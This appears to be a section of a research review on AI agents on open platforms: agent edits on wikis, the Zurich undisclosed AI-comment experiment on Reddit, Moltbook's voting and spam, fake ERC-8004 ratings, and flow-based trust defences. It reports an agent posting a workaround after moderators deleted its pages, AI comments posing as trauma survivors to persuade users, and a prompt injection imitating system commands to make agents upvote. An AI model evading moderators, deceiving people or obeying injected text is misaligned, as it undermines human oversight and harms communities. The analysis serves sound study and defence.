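Other neglected sites are a better comparison. If a lack of patrolling were enough to attract thousands of agent edits, more of these sites should have received them. Fortune (2026) reported that agents made close to 30 edits between May and July on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites by the time Axios published *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, but most of these had only a handful of posts, and much of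 the evidence was unconfirmed.

Chance and imitation may account for much of the concentration. A message board is useful only if others read it. Once a few agents had left useful answers on DseWiki, later agents had a reason to add theirs there rather than start on an empty site, so a small early lead could grow into nearly all of the traffic.

The agents may also have had different tasks. Those on Wikimedia's sites mostly requested data, which Wikimedia has plenty of, while those on DseWiki looked for one another's answers. Access probably mattered too. About 98.5% of the suspected DseWiki edits came from Microsoft's cloud computing service, and Wikipedia often blocks editing from the addresses of such services. These blocks prevent edits even when no patroller is online.

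Part of the gap may exist because agents were easier to detect on DseWiki, where almost any recent edit was suspicious and many accounts had OpenAI in their names. On Wikimedia's sites, the investigators had to pick out a few agents from an enormous number of ordinary edits. They could easily have missed some that used plain names and wrote sensible text.

DseWiki's moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June, and one agent responded by posting a workaround for the others on a backup page. The agents' activity stopped abruptly, but only after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had discovered the agents and shut them down. If so, OpenAI achieved more by switching the agents off than a few moderators did by working on the wiki.

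### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

AI-written comments posted at a human pace had already gone unnoticed on Reddit. Users of the subreddit r/changemyview post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there to measure how persuasive a language model could be. They did not tell the users or the moderators, although the subreddit's rules forbade undisclosed AI-written comments.

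The accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first used the recipient's earlier posts to guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. The researchers say they checked each comment before posting it, so these accounts were less independent than TomWikiAssist claimed to be.

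The researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments in about four months, or some 14 a day. The moderators later listed 13 accounts and noted that Reddit had already removed others, so each account averaged about one comment a day. Reddit's systems evidently detected some of the activity, but the experiment continued, and the researchers wrote in their draft paper that users never raised the possibility of AI. The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers afterwards and told the subreddit on 26 April 2025.

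The draft reported that the AI's comments earned deltas three to six times as often as a baseline of human comments. The gap doesn't measure skill at arguing alone, because the AI could invent a history of abuse or discrimination to suit its argument. Such a story can be persuasive in itself, and honest commenters could not make one up. The researchers decided not to publish after the protests, so the result never went through a full review.

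The researchers defended the secrecy by saying that people would have behaved differently if they had known about the AI. The moderators replied that this did not justify experimenting on people without their consent, least of all with invented trauma. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and Reddit's chief legal officer said the company would make formal legal demands.

Moderators had doubted for some time that they could spot such comments. In *"There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing"*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed 15 moderators of subreddits that restricted AI-generated content. The moderators had no reliable detection software and relied on rules of thumb that were time-consuming and often wrong. Talking to members about what the community would accept helped limit the disruption. That works with people who care about the community's opinion, but probably not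 with an operator who has already decided to break the rules.

The title quotes one of the moderators, and the Zurich experiment supports the remark. Moderators normally learn only about the AI text they catch, so they can't calculate how much they miss. Here the researchers revealed their accounts, which gave a rare chance to see how undetected comments fared.

### Asking users to show that they are human

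If a platform can no longer detect agents by their text and pace, it can check the account holder instead. In March 2026 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the site would label permitted bots and might require accounts with signs of automation to confirm that a person was behind them. Most users would never face the check, and those who did could use a passkey (a login stored on a phone or computer and usually unlocked with a fingerprint, face or PIN) or an outside verification service.

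Verification raises privacy concerns. People use Reddit under invented names to discuss abuse, illness, debt and sexuality, and a check that linked those names to identity documents could do serious harm if the records leaked. The concern is reasonable, since the chat service Discord said in October 2025 that a breach at a contractor might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Huffman replied that Reddit wanted to know whether a person was behind an account, not who that person was, and preferred methods that revealed as little as possible.

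That answers much of the objection when the method is a passkey, which gives Reddit no name or photograph. But a check proves less when its link to a particular person is weaker. A passkey shows that someone has a suitable device, but not that they have only one account or will write the next comment themselves. The Zurich researchers could have confirmed they were human whenever Reddit asked, and so could TomWikiAssist's operator.

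Verification should still make it harder to run thousands of accounts, because somebody has to complete each check. It does much less to stop one person with a dozen accounts. Reddit asks only accounts that already look automated to verify, so an account that posts one well-written comment a day may never be asked.

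## Voting and spam control on Moltbook, a network of AI agents

Moltbook, where TomWikiAssist posted about its dispute with Wikipedia's editors, is a copy of Reddit for AI agents. Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr launched it in January 2026. Reddit wants to know that people are behind its accounts, whereas people are on Moltbook only to watch. Moltbook has topic forums (called submolts), threaded comments, upvotes, downvotes and karma, so it is a fairly direct test of whether a voting system designed for people also works for AI agents.

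Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 for an undisclosed sum and hired both founders for its AI research division, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026). The site is still running but is much quieter. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers the period from its launch to 6 October. The number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 soon after the launch and has since fallen by more than 90%. The site still received about 10,000 posts a day in October, but only a few dozen new agents a day started posting or commenting.

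### How an agent joins

Moltbook's agents typically run on OpenClaw, the program behind TomWikiAssist. An owner points the agent to a public instruction file, and the agent registers itself with a single request to the site. The owner then confirms ownership of the agent by email and with a post on X.

The instruction file directs the agent to add Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a list of recurring tasks that OpenClaw works through every 30 minutes by default. Each time, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it. In the site's first weeks, the steps were to read the feed, perhaps comment on a post and perhaps write one. Because agents download the checklist again each time, Moltbook can change what thousands of them do by editing one file. Wikipedia and Reddit have no comparable control over their users.

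Moltbook also publishes a file of rules and a reference document describing everything an agent can do on the site. Owners write separate files that set the agent's personality and interests.

### Votes that filtered very little

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) draws on 40 days of Moltbook activity, from 27 January to 9 March. It also uses 41 archived copies of the platform's instruction files to compare what agents did before and after each change to the instructions.

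| | Posts | Comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number collected | 1.3 million | 6.7 million |
| Share with no upvotes | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Total upvotes | 3,156,630 | 851,483 |
| Total downvotes | 19,340 | 1,084 |

Downvotes made up about 0.6% of the votes on Moltbook posts, while on Reddit they usually make up 10 to 20%, according to the paper. Steemit's users had a financial reason not to downvote, but Moltbook's agents rarely downvoted even though it cost them nothing.

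The agents had plenty of spam to downvote. In the data, 10% of posts and 1.1% of comments are marked as spam, and the true figures are probably much higher. In the largest submolt, about 533,000 of the 831,889 posts (64%) were automated commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens, which is four times the number of posts marked as spam on the whole site. By October, De Marzo and colleagues had found that roughly half of the comments they had stored, some 10 million, came from bots flooding fewer than 1% of posts.

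Votes did not penalise the worst accounts either. Zerhoudi and colleagues used software to label posts and comments as safe, edgy, toxic, manipulative or malicious. The ten accounts with the most content in the last three groups received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, 165 of which went to one account. That is 368 upvotes for each downvote, compared with about 190 for all accounts in the analysis. The software surely mislabelled many individual posts, but better labels would be unlikely to reverse such a lopsided ratio.

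The simplest explanation is that the checklist included commenting but not voting. The reference document recommended upvoting helpful posts, but an agent could complete the checklist without doing so.

Human voters also have motives that agents may lack. People who downvote junk on Reddit are often annoyed by it and want to see less of it, whereas a bad feed does an agent no harm. Language models also tend to be agreeable, and a classifier built to detect arguments between comments found disagreement in only 0.01% of cases. The classifier was trained on human debates, so it may have missed some of the ways agents disagree.

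Another possible reason is that Moltbook's forums did not have separate memberships with their own standards. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared five forums that exist on both Moltbook and Reddit, on subjects such as philosophy and trading. About 34% of the agents posted in more than one of the five, compared with 0.5% of the Reddit users. Part of that gap exists because the five forums made up a much larger share of early Moltbook than of Reddit.

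Karma was no more informative than votes. The agent with the most karma had about 235,000 points and only four posts. No post in the data had more than 7,858 upvotes, so those four could have earned at most about 31,000 points. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that somebody allocated the karma from outside. Votes on comments or deleted posts could account for some of it, but the score gave newcomers little reason to trust the agent.

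Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker. It reports that a post's length and links barely predict its upvotes and concludes that votes ignore quality, but length and links are poor measures of quality. It also treats the typical wait for a first comment, 55 seconds, as too short for an agent to read a post and write a reply, but a language model can do both in a few seconds. Posts could also be seen quickly, because if 15,000 agents each check the feed every 30 minutes, about eight of them look at it every second.

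### The floods of 31 January

In *When Agents Talk*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) documented two spam campaigns that hit Moltbook four days after it opened. Both came from the accounts Hackerclaw and thehackerman, which probably had the same operator.

The first campaign began with a single post at 04:24 UTC, apparently a test. At 15:49, 199 copies appeared within a minute, and another 4,999 appeared at 16:06. The message was an offer to trade karma for karma and ended with "No more humans". A last burst that evening brought the total to 5,295 posts.

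The second started at 16:33 and added 1,884 posts over about three and a half hours. The posts looked like friendly greetings but contained a prompt injection, text written so that an AI agent will mistake it for an instruction. The injection imitated hidden system commands to upvote and follow. 10a Labs did not measure how many agents obeyed.

Together, the campaigns made up 3% of the posts that 10a Labs collected over 17 days. An ordinary script could have run them without an AI agent, by sending the same text to Moltbook's API thousands of times.

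In early February, Moltbook added a verification puzzle that was supposed to let AI agents in and keep people and simple scripts out, whereas most websites use such puzzles to keep programs out. 10a Labs point out that a person could solve the puzzle by hand, or have a language model solve it, and then post whatever they liked. At the price used earlier for writing spam emails, a model could handle a 300-token puzzle for about a hundredth of a cent, so the test added almost nothing to the cost of abuse.

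Zerhoudi and colleagues date the test to 25 February, when a mathematical puzzle appeared in the instructions. But in their data, 60% of posts from the previous week already counted as verified, so Moltbook was probably extending or replacing an earlier version. In the week after the change, posts rose from about 12,200 to 31,600 a day, and the share marked as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. They conclude that the test did not reduce spam.

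That judgment may be too harsh. Posts were supposed to stay hidden until their authors passed the test, and the share that passed fell from 60.3% to 27.6%. Verified posts therefore rose only from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day, while the rest of the surge mostly remained pending. If Moltbook really hid pending posts, the test kept most of the surge out of view. The paper does not report how much of the spam was in verified posts, which is needed to judge the test.

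### Hard limits and advice

Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to Moltbook's instruction files and compared activity in the week before each change with activity in the week after (four days for the last change). They conclude that hard constraints, such as rate limits and content filters, changed behaviour immediately, while agents ignored advice until it became a step in the checklist.

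Their clearest example of a hard constraint is the caps introduced on 8 February, which limited a new agent to three posts, 20 comments and joining one new community in its first 24 hours. The comment figures below are total actions minus posts.

| Average for a new agent's first day | Week before | Week after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts and comments | 32.91 | 3.96 |
| Posts | 3.78 | 3.57 |
| Comments | 29.1 | 0.4 |
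| Communities used | 1.42 | 1.04 |

Total activity per new agent fell by 88% after the caps took effect. However, new agents still averaged 3.57 posts, above the cap of three, so either Moltbook did not enforce the cap on every new agent or the researchers measured the first day differently from Moltbook.

The drop in comments is too large for the new cap of 20 a day to explain. Moltbook's rules had limited every agent to 100 comments a day since 31 January. If agents kept to that limit, the new cap would have left each with at least a fifth of its previous comments, so the average would have fallen from 29.1 to no less than 5.8. It fell to 0.4. A few agents making thousands of comments each could have produced the earlier average, but only if the older limit was not working.

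A site-wide drop in commenting explains the fall among new agents better than the caps do. Comments across the site peaked at 2.2 million in a day between 4 and 6 February, just before the caps, and fell below 10,000 a day on 11 and 12 February, just after them. This drop of more than 99% was about the same as the fall among new agents. The cause could have been a fault, a wider restriction or the end of a flood of comments. The number of new agents also rose from 24,478 in the first week to 68,629 in the second, and many of the later arrivals may have been scripts that only posted.

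The content filter is even less convincing. It was only a request in the reference document that agents not promote cryptocurrency in the largest submolt, so it was not a hard limit in the usual sense. Cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day. But their share of the submolt fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, which means that all other posts there fell by about 79%. If cryptocurrency posts had fallen at that same rate, they would have dropped to about 5,100 a day, so the request can account for roughly 900 of the 20,000 cryptocurrency posts a day that disappeared.

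The main test of whether advice becomes effective once it is on the checklist came around 1 March, when the checklist was completely redesigned. The new version made replying to comments on one's own posts the top priority, encouraged upvoting, and told agents not to post just because time had passed.

- Posts fell by 48%, from 33,868 to 17,616 a day.
- The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%.
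- The share of posts with an upvote fell from 62.5% to 60.9%.
- Authors took part in 12.7% of their own threads, compared with 13.1% before.

The fall in posting is consistent with the new instruction, though posting had been unusually high since late February. The instructions to upvote and reply had almost no visible effect. Four days is a short time, and the researchers say the question remains open. The best support for their view is still that, early on, commenting was on the checklist and very common, while voting was not on it and very rare.

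So Moltbook provides some evidence that agents follow their checklists, but little about limits that software enforces. It evidently did not apply its own limits to every agent. The rules allowed 100 comments a day, with a 20-second wait between comments. Yet among the 100 busiest agents that stayed active, 26% of the gaps between actions were shorter than a second, and one agent made 58,995 posts and comments in 40 days.

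### Human-like patterns

De Marzo and colleagues see more order on Moltbook. After removing the flooded posts, they found several patterns known from human sites. Most posts got little attention and a few got an enormous amount. Comments slowed as a post aged, as they do on Twitter, with a ten-hour-old post receiving them at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. This pattern held from February to August.

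Zerhoudi and colleagues report that in 86% of threads nobody replied to a comment, but many of those threads had only one or two comments. Among threads with at least 25 comments, only 13% had no such replies. However, agents rarely replied back and forth for long. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) likewise found that most exchanges on Moltbook were one-way and that mutual exchanges were far more common on Reddit.

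These patterns don't show that votes worked as a filter. A site that shows popular posts to more agents will produce a few huge successes even if those posts are no better than the rest. De Marzo and colleagues attribute the patterns to agents following the majority. Even in their much longer record, downvotes were only 0.31% of votes.

The researchers did find one clear difference between the agents and people. On Reddit, a discussion with 100 times as many comments has about 100 times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, it has about 38 times as many. The missing checklist step does not explain this by itself, because if agents were equally reluctant to vote everywhere, upvotes would fall by the same proportion in large and small discussions. The researchers ruled out hidden downvotes, the author's standing, late-arriving comments and heated arguments, and have no explanation yet.

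Manik and Wang, as summarised by Zerhoudi and colleagues, found that about 18% of 39,026 Moltbook posts contained language urging others to act, but that toxic replies were rare. They suggest that agents were regulating themselves much as human communities do. A simpler explanation for the rarity of toxic replies is that models trained to be agreeable seldom insult anyone. Such models may also fail to object when another account posts a dangerous command. Self-regulation would show up as objections, warnings or downvotes, but downvotes at least were almost absent.

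### Who was behind the accounts

Moltbook advertised more than 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz, cited by De Marzo and colleagues, found that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 agents each. A script could create accounts in bulk. Only about 12% of the registered agents ever posted or commented.

Zerhoudi and colleagues inferred instead that there were no bot farms, because almost all of the 106,916 X accounts they found linked to agents had exactly one agent. Timing probably explains some of the difference, since Wiz investigated in the first weeks and many owners joined later. But the inference is weak, because a person with 50 agents could link each to a separate X account, and X accounts cost about ten cents. Of the linked accounts, 71% had neither a profile picture nor a description, and the typical one had no followers.

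It is also unclear how much of the activity came from AI agents. An unsecured database let people post as agents, and The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that people had staged some of the most famous posts, including one in which an agent seemed to call for a secret language that humans could not read. De Marzo and colleagues reply that there was far too much activity for people to have directed each interaction. The volume rules out people typing most of the posts, but not simple scripts like the one that probably posted 4,999 copies in a minute. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) concludes that public records alone cannot show how far the agents' own decisions determined their behavior.

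Even a genuine AI agent follows its owner's instructions. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 agents on Moltbook for a week. Five of them used the same model and checklist and differed only in the file that described their personality. Posts and comments averaged 9 words for the agent told to speak rarely and 261 for the one designed to explain things. Each personality was tested on only one agent, so chance may have affected the exact figures, but it is unlikely to explain a 28-fold difference.

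Wilson and colleagues also wrote their own checklist and set their own schedule. Any owner can do this, so some agents may never have seen Moltbook's changes to its files, which further complicates the comparisons before and after each change. Because owners can choose their agents' instructions, the voting data are also limited in what they show about AI agents in general. Probably few owners asked their agents to downvote spam, and none of these studies compared agents that had such an instruction with agents that did not.

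## Fake ratings in a public registry of AI agents

A misleading karma score on Moltbook did little harm because not much depended on it. Ratings matter more when AI agents hire and pay one another, since an agent may use them to choose which unfamiliar agent to pay. ERC-8004, a standard that went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, lets agents register and receive ratings publicly. According to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), people from the wallet maker MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed the standard. It was still a draft in September 2026, although its registries ran on more than twenty blockchains.

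### Registration, ratings and the second account

An agent gets a rating in four steps:

1. The owner registers the agent in the Identity Registry, which creates a numbered token for it. Whoever holds the token owns the agent. The owner can attach a file that describes the agent and how to reach it, or leave this blank.
2. A customer finds the agent, hires it and pays it. The payment takes place outside the standard.
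3. The customer sends a rating to the Reputation Registry. It consists of a number, up to two labels such as "uptime", and an optional link to a longer review, which can include proof of payment.
4. Other agents read the ratings before they hire. They can ask for the average from reviewers they select, but the registry has no official score.

The Reputation Registry rejects ratings from the agent's owner and from any account the owner has authorised to manage the agent. It does not check whether a reviewer has ever used the agent. The software only compares account addresses, and anyone can create a blockchain account without showing ID. The owner can therefore open a second account, send it a few cents for transaction fees and post a rating from there. A tutorial by the infrastructure company Quicknode (2026) lists rejected self-ratings as a common error and tells developers to "Connect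 a different wallet."

An account can rate the same agent repeatedly, so one extra account is enough to submit any number of ratings. Steemit users gained no extra voting weight by splitting their stake among many accounts. A plain average has no such safeguard, because it counts every rating in full.

The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) let customers rate an agent only after the agent had authorised them. That would have made it harder to sabotage a rival's ratings, but an owner could still authorise fake customers. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site stated in its security notes that authorisation "only partially mitigates spam" and left it to others to build systems for judging reviewers. The version now in use has no authorisation step.

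An owner may not need to fake a record. Singh warns that an agent's token can be transferred like any other token, and the agent's ratings go with it.

### What the registry contained

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
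| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of pushing an agent's average to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil accounts | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once flagged ratings are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

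Of the 173,473 registered agents, only about 12,000 (7%) listed a service, and some of those services probably didn't work. When the commercial tracker ASPERN contacted 2,088 agent hosts on 30 November 2026, only 279 responded successfully. Many registrations came from scripts. The same description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 of them, nearly all on BSC. But not all bulk registration is suspicious. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed nearly all of them on to different addresses.

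Ratings were cheap to manipulate because most agents had so few. If an agent has two ratings that average 85 and customers look for an average of at least 90, one fake rating of 100 is enough to reach it. An agent with 200 ratings and the same average would need 100 fake ones, but these would cost only 27 cents in total on Base. On all three blockchains, the median agent needed one fake rating, so the median cost in the table is the transaction fee for one rating.

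This calculation assumes a maximum rating of 100, but the registry accepts almost any number, positive or negative. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. A program that reads the ratings can easily discard such a number. Labels that mean different things to different reviewers are harder to deal with. For instance, some people scored agents out of 5 under the label "review", and others scored them out of 100.

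The registry has since grown, but most agents still have very few reviewers. Around the start of December 2026, ASPERN counted 911,582 ratings, a third of them from ten addresses. Of the 236,802 agents with any rating, 92% had exactly one reviewer.

### How the study flagged reviewers

A new blockchain account must pay a transaction fee to post a rating, so somebody usually has to send it money first, and the blockchain records who did. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on. They grouped reviewers whose money came from the same source, including across different blockchains, and flagged the groups as Sybil accounts.

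Grouping reviewers by their first funder can mislabel honest people. Suppose two strangers buy cryptocurrency on the same exchange and withdraw it to new accounts. The exchange may pay both from one account, which then counts as their shared first funder. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain and can hold money) as funders, but they do not mention excluding exchanges. A company that gives its users a little money to get started would also make them look like a group. Xiong and colleagues call the groups "candidate" campaigns when they explain the method, but they write more firmly in the abstract that the reviewers "exhibit coordinated Sybil behavior".

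The method can also miss fakes. Someone on Base funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts never made another transaction. The flagged totals leave out groups like this because a contract funded them.

The behaviour of the largest groups is stronger evidence that they are coordinated than their shared funding alone. On BSC, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings on that blockchain, and 73% of the group's ratings were a score of 70. Unconnected customers of the same exchange could also share a funder, but they would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

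Some of these groups may not have been trying to promote agents. Xiong and colleagues took agents that also had ratings from unflagged reviewers and recalculated their scores without the flagged ratings. On Ethereum, flagged ratings had raised the median score by 11 points, and by nearly 16 for agents that listed a service, which looks like promotion. On BSC they had lowered it by 9 points, and on Base they made almost no difference. Flagged reviewers on Base also rated more than 11,000 agents that had no registration file, so there was little for a customer to find. Some of these reviewers may have been automated scoring services, or people hoping to be rewarded for activity.

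Even so, a customer who counts 20 accounts run by one operator as 20 independent opinions will be misled, whether or not the operator meant to cheat.

Relying on reviews with proof of payment, as Singh suggests, would have helped very little. Only 770 ratings on Base claimed to have this proof, and 92.6% of them came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. The registry doesn't verify the proof, so a reviewer can make it up. Confirming the payment would not be enough either, because an owner can pay their own agent from a second account and get the money back.

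### How good a filter would have to be

By the profitability condition, if each fake rating costs $0.0027 to post and earns $1 when it gets through, posting them is profitable unless the defence stops more than 99.7%. An operator could post 10,000 for $27 and break even if 27 got through. On Ethereum, where a rating costs $0.055, the defence would need to stop more than 94.5%.

The $1 is a plausible assumption. Agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace had received a median of $0.70 and a mean of $16.74. A fake rating would usually bring in only part of an agent's income, but even a small amount would cover the rating's price.

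Google claims a rate that high for Gmail's spam filter, but the detector for Steemit's posting bots fell well short of it. Flagging accounts that share a funding source would probably work less well once operators knew about it, because they could fund each account separately through an exchange.

Raising the cost of a rating would make fake ratings much easier to filter out, but payments between agents are often about one cent, and few honest customers would spend 50 cents to review a one-cent purchase. Xiong and colleagues recommend making it cost more to influence a score when more money depends on it, for example by giving more weight to reviewers who have paid more. This works only if operators' payments to themselves don't count.

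### Trust as a limited flow

Maximum flow offers a way to discount those payments. It is the largest amount that can pass through a network from one point to another when each link has a limited capacity. Here the links are payments or other relationships between accounts, and their capacities are in dollars.

Suppose Ann trusts two other buyers, Ben and Cat, for up to $10 each. Ben has paid $3 to an account controlled by Zed, and Cat has paid $2 to another. Zed has 1,000 fake accounts, which have sent each other millions of dollars in circles. Ann's trust can reach these accounts only through Ben's $3 payment or Cat's $2 payment, so all 1,000 together can receive at most $5 of it. Creating another 1,000 accounts would not raise that limit, but larger payments from people Ann trusts would.

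The 1,000 accounts are limited to $5 in total only if they have to share that amount. A program that rates each account separately could give every one of them a rating of $5, because money moves freely among them. This difference matters for the two systems below because one ranks sellers separately and the other limits how much buyers can have at risk at once. Both build on Bazaar, an earlier system for limiting fraud in online marketplaces.

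### Anduin: ranking sellers by past payments

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) ranks sellers using payments that agents have already made through x402, a system that lets a program pay for a single web request. Its data cover 66.1 million payments from March to August 2026, worth $6.1 million in total, with a median of one cent.

Anduin starts with the sellers a buyer already pays. It finds other customers of those sellers and looks at where else they spend money. Suppose a buyer has paid a familiar seller $4. One other customer has paid $8 to that seller and $8 to a new one, and another has paid $1 to each. Ramji and colleagues compare three ways to rate the new seller:

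- Ordinary maximum flow gives $4, because all trust has to pass through the buyer's own $4 payment.
- Calculating the flow through each customer separately and adding the results gives $4 + $1 = $5.
- The "amplified" version counts the buyer's $4 once for each of the two customers and lets them share the total, which gives $8.

To promote a fake seller, an attacker has to create fake customers and have them spend money at sellers the buyer already uses. Those sellers keep the money. Ramji and colleagues prove that if the fake customers spend m dollars there, the fake seller's rating cannot exceed m in any of the three versions, however many fake customers there are. Payments from the fake customers to the fake seller cost the attacker only transaction fees, because the attacker keeps the rest.

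They tested the ratings on 813 buyers who paid an established seller for the first time in the 30 days after 21 June. The amplified version ranked the right seller first for 22.8% of them. The figure was 23.2% for collaborative filtering, a standard method that counts how many similar customers use each seller, and 3.7% for ranking sellers by their total number of customers.

The researchers then simulated an attacker who could add one fake seller and unlimited fake customers. They calculated the minimum the attacker would have to spend to move the seller up all 813 buyers' lists.

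| Position reached | Collaborative filtering | Number of customers | Anduin, amplified version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | $358 | $217,539 | $8,259 |
| Top 5 | $138 | $7,350 | $1,661 |
| Top 10 | $100 | $848 | $1,145 |
| Top 25 | $50 | $310 | $554 |

The claim that Anduin is 23 times harder to manipulate applies only to first place and only in comparison with collaborative filtering, where reaching first place costs an attacker $358 rather than $8,259. For lower positions, Anduin is 11 or 12 times harder to manipulate. Counting customers makes first place far more expensive to reach than Anduin does, but it is so inaccurate that few buyers would want to use it. Anduin's main achievement is to match the accuracy of collaborative filtering almost exactly while making attacks much more expensive.

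The protection is weakest for the buyers most worth attacking. The largest buyer had spent $12,612 in 90 days, and an attacker could reach first place on that buyer's list for $291. The attacker would recover that money by earning 2.3% of what the buyer had spent. With collaborative filtering, the attack would cost only $1.86. Because Anduin rates sellers separately, the attacker could use the same $291 to support several fake sellers at once for little more than the extra transaction fees.

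The proof also assumes that the attacker controls none of the sellers the buyer already uses. This is a strong assumption in a market where a typical purchase costs one cent. An attacker could run a cheap, genuine service until the buyer had used it. The fake customers could then spend their money at the attacker's service and lose only the fees.

### AgentValve: limiting the money at risk

Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, use the flow to decide whether a payment may go ahead. If Ann wants to pay one of Zed's accounts $3, AgentValve looks for routes with at least $3 of unused capacity and reserves it. Only $2 of the original $5 is then available for payments to any of Zed's accounts until Ann reports how the purchase went:

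- If Ann is satisfied, the $3 becomes available again and Ann gains a direct link to the seller, also worth $3.
- If Ann is neutral or doesn't respond in time, the $3 becomes available again but no new link appears.
- If Ann reports a bad result, the $3 of capacity disappears permanently.

Because of these reservations, the $5 limit applies to all 1,000 accounts combined. Zhang and colleagues added up to 10,000 fake accounts to simulated networks, and with AgentValve the amount at risk stayed at the limit. Under two simpler policies, based on the number or total value of a seller's positive reports, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of fakes. AgentValve's result follows from the mathematics, because the test kept the links from honest accounts to the fakes fixed. It confirms that the software works as designed, but it doesn't show how many such links a real swindler could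 obtain.

The limit applies to the money at risk at any one time, so total losses can exceed it. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the deadline, the capacity returns and Zed can take another $5. Zed could also serve customers honestly for a while, collect new links from their positive reports, and then cheat on a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

Attackers can also pose as buyers, pay honest sellers, build up capacity, and then leave false complaints that destroy trust between honest accounts. AgentValve limits this damage by restricting the length of routes. If routes have at most six links, each dollar paid to honest sellers can destroy no more than $5 of capacity between honest accounts.

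This protection also causes honest users' payments to be rejected. The researchers built a network of 1,055 accounts from real Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments of about $12 or less. The network could not carry 44 of them by any route, and even the most generous settings allowed only 50. Nearly all payments went through on larger, denser artificial networks, so the problem might shrink as the market grows. But *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that agents currently rarely rate each other and that the network of ratings is sparse.

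Approving a simple payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in Ethereum fees, which is reasonable for a $12 purchase but several times the price of a typical one-cent request. A cheaper blockchain would reduce the fee.

### What newcomers have to pay

Newcomers have no existing links through which trust can reach them. In Anduin, a new buyer sees no ratings. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a vetted list of sellers, and a single payment is then enough to produce some ratings. A buyer sees no rating for a new seller until another customer of the buyer's usual sellers pays the new one. The seller pays no fee for this, but an honest newcomer may wait a long time for such a customer. Even among the 813 test buyers, about 9% next chose a seller missing from their list.

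AgentValve lets a new seller pay a non-refundable fee and receive the same amount of capacity from a "TrustRoot", one of a set of accounts that the system trusts from the start. A seller with no other links has to pay $5 to accept $5 of payments at a time. An honest seller can reuse the capacity after each successful sale, and one that charges a cent per request could begin with a fee of 5 cents and have five sales pending. A swindler who pays $5 and steals $5 only breaks even, unless the fraud goes unnoticed long enough to repeat. The fee is much like the dues that Friedman and Resnick described for newcomers to systems where people can easily change pseudonyms, except that the newcomer pays in cash.

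A new buyer pays no entry fee in AgentValve. The buyer's first payment can go through a TrustRoot, but only to a seller that already has enough unused capacity from that TrustRoot. If the buyer reports a good result, the payment creates the buyer's first link.

The TrustRoots bring back some of the central authority that an open registry was meant to avoid. Whoever sets up the system chooses them and decides how much capacity they can grant. The limit on losses also assumes that they are all honest.

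## What the platform record implies for overseeing many AI agents

AgentValve depends on a few accounts that everyone trusts, and most plans for overseeing many AI agents depend on a similar authority. Platforms have tried rough versions of the measures in these plans, often against opponents who stood to make money. Their record can show which measures have failed against simpler programs, though it can't prove that a measure would work on AI agents.

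### Three proposals

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, start from a possibility that they think safety research has neglected. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a network of more limited agents. One agent might find a company's filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them. Together they could produce a financial report that none could write alone. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, call this "patchwork AGI". They propose that such agents should trade in a controlled market, separated from the open internet, with four layers of defence:

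- **Market design** sets the rules for identity, reputation, deposits and automatic halts.
- **Baseline agent safety** requires each agent to meet minimum standards before it enters, such as resistance to manipulation and a reliable off switch.
- **Monitoring and oversight** uses software and trained people to look for dangers that the rules did not foresee.
- **Regulation** adds legal liability, insurance and international standards.

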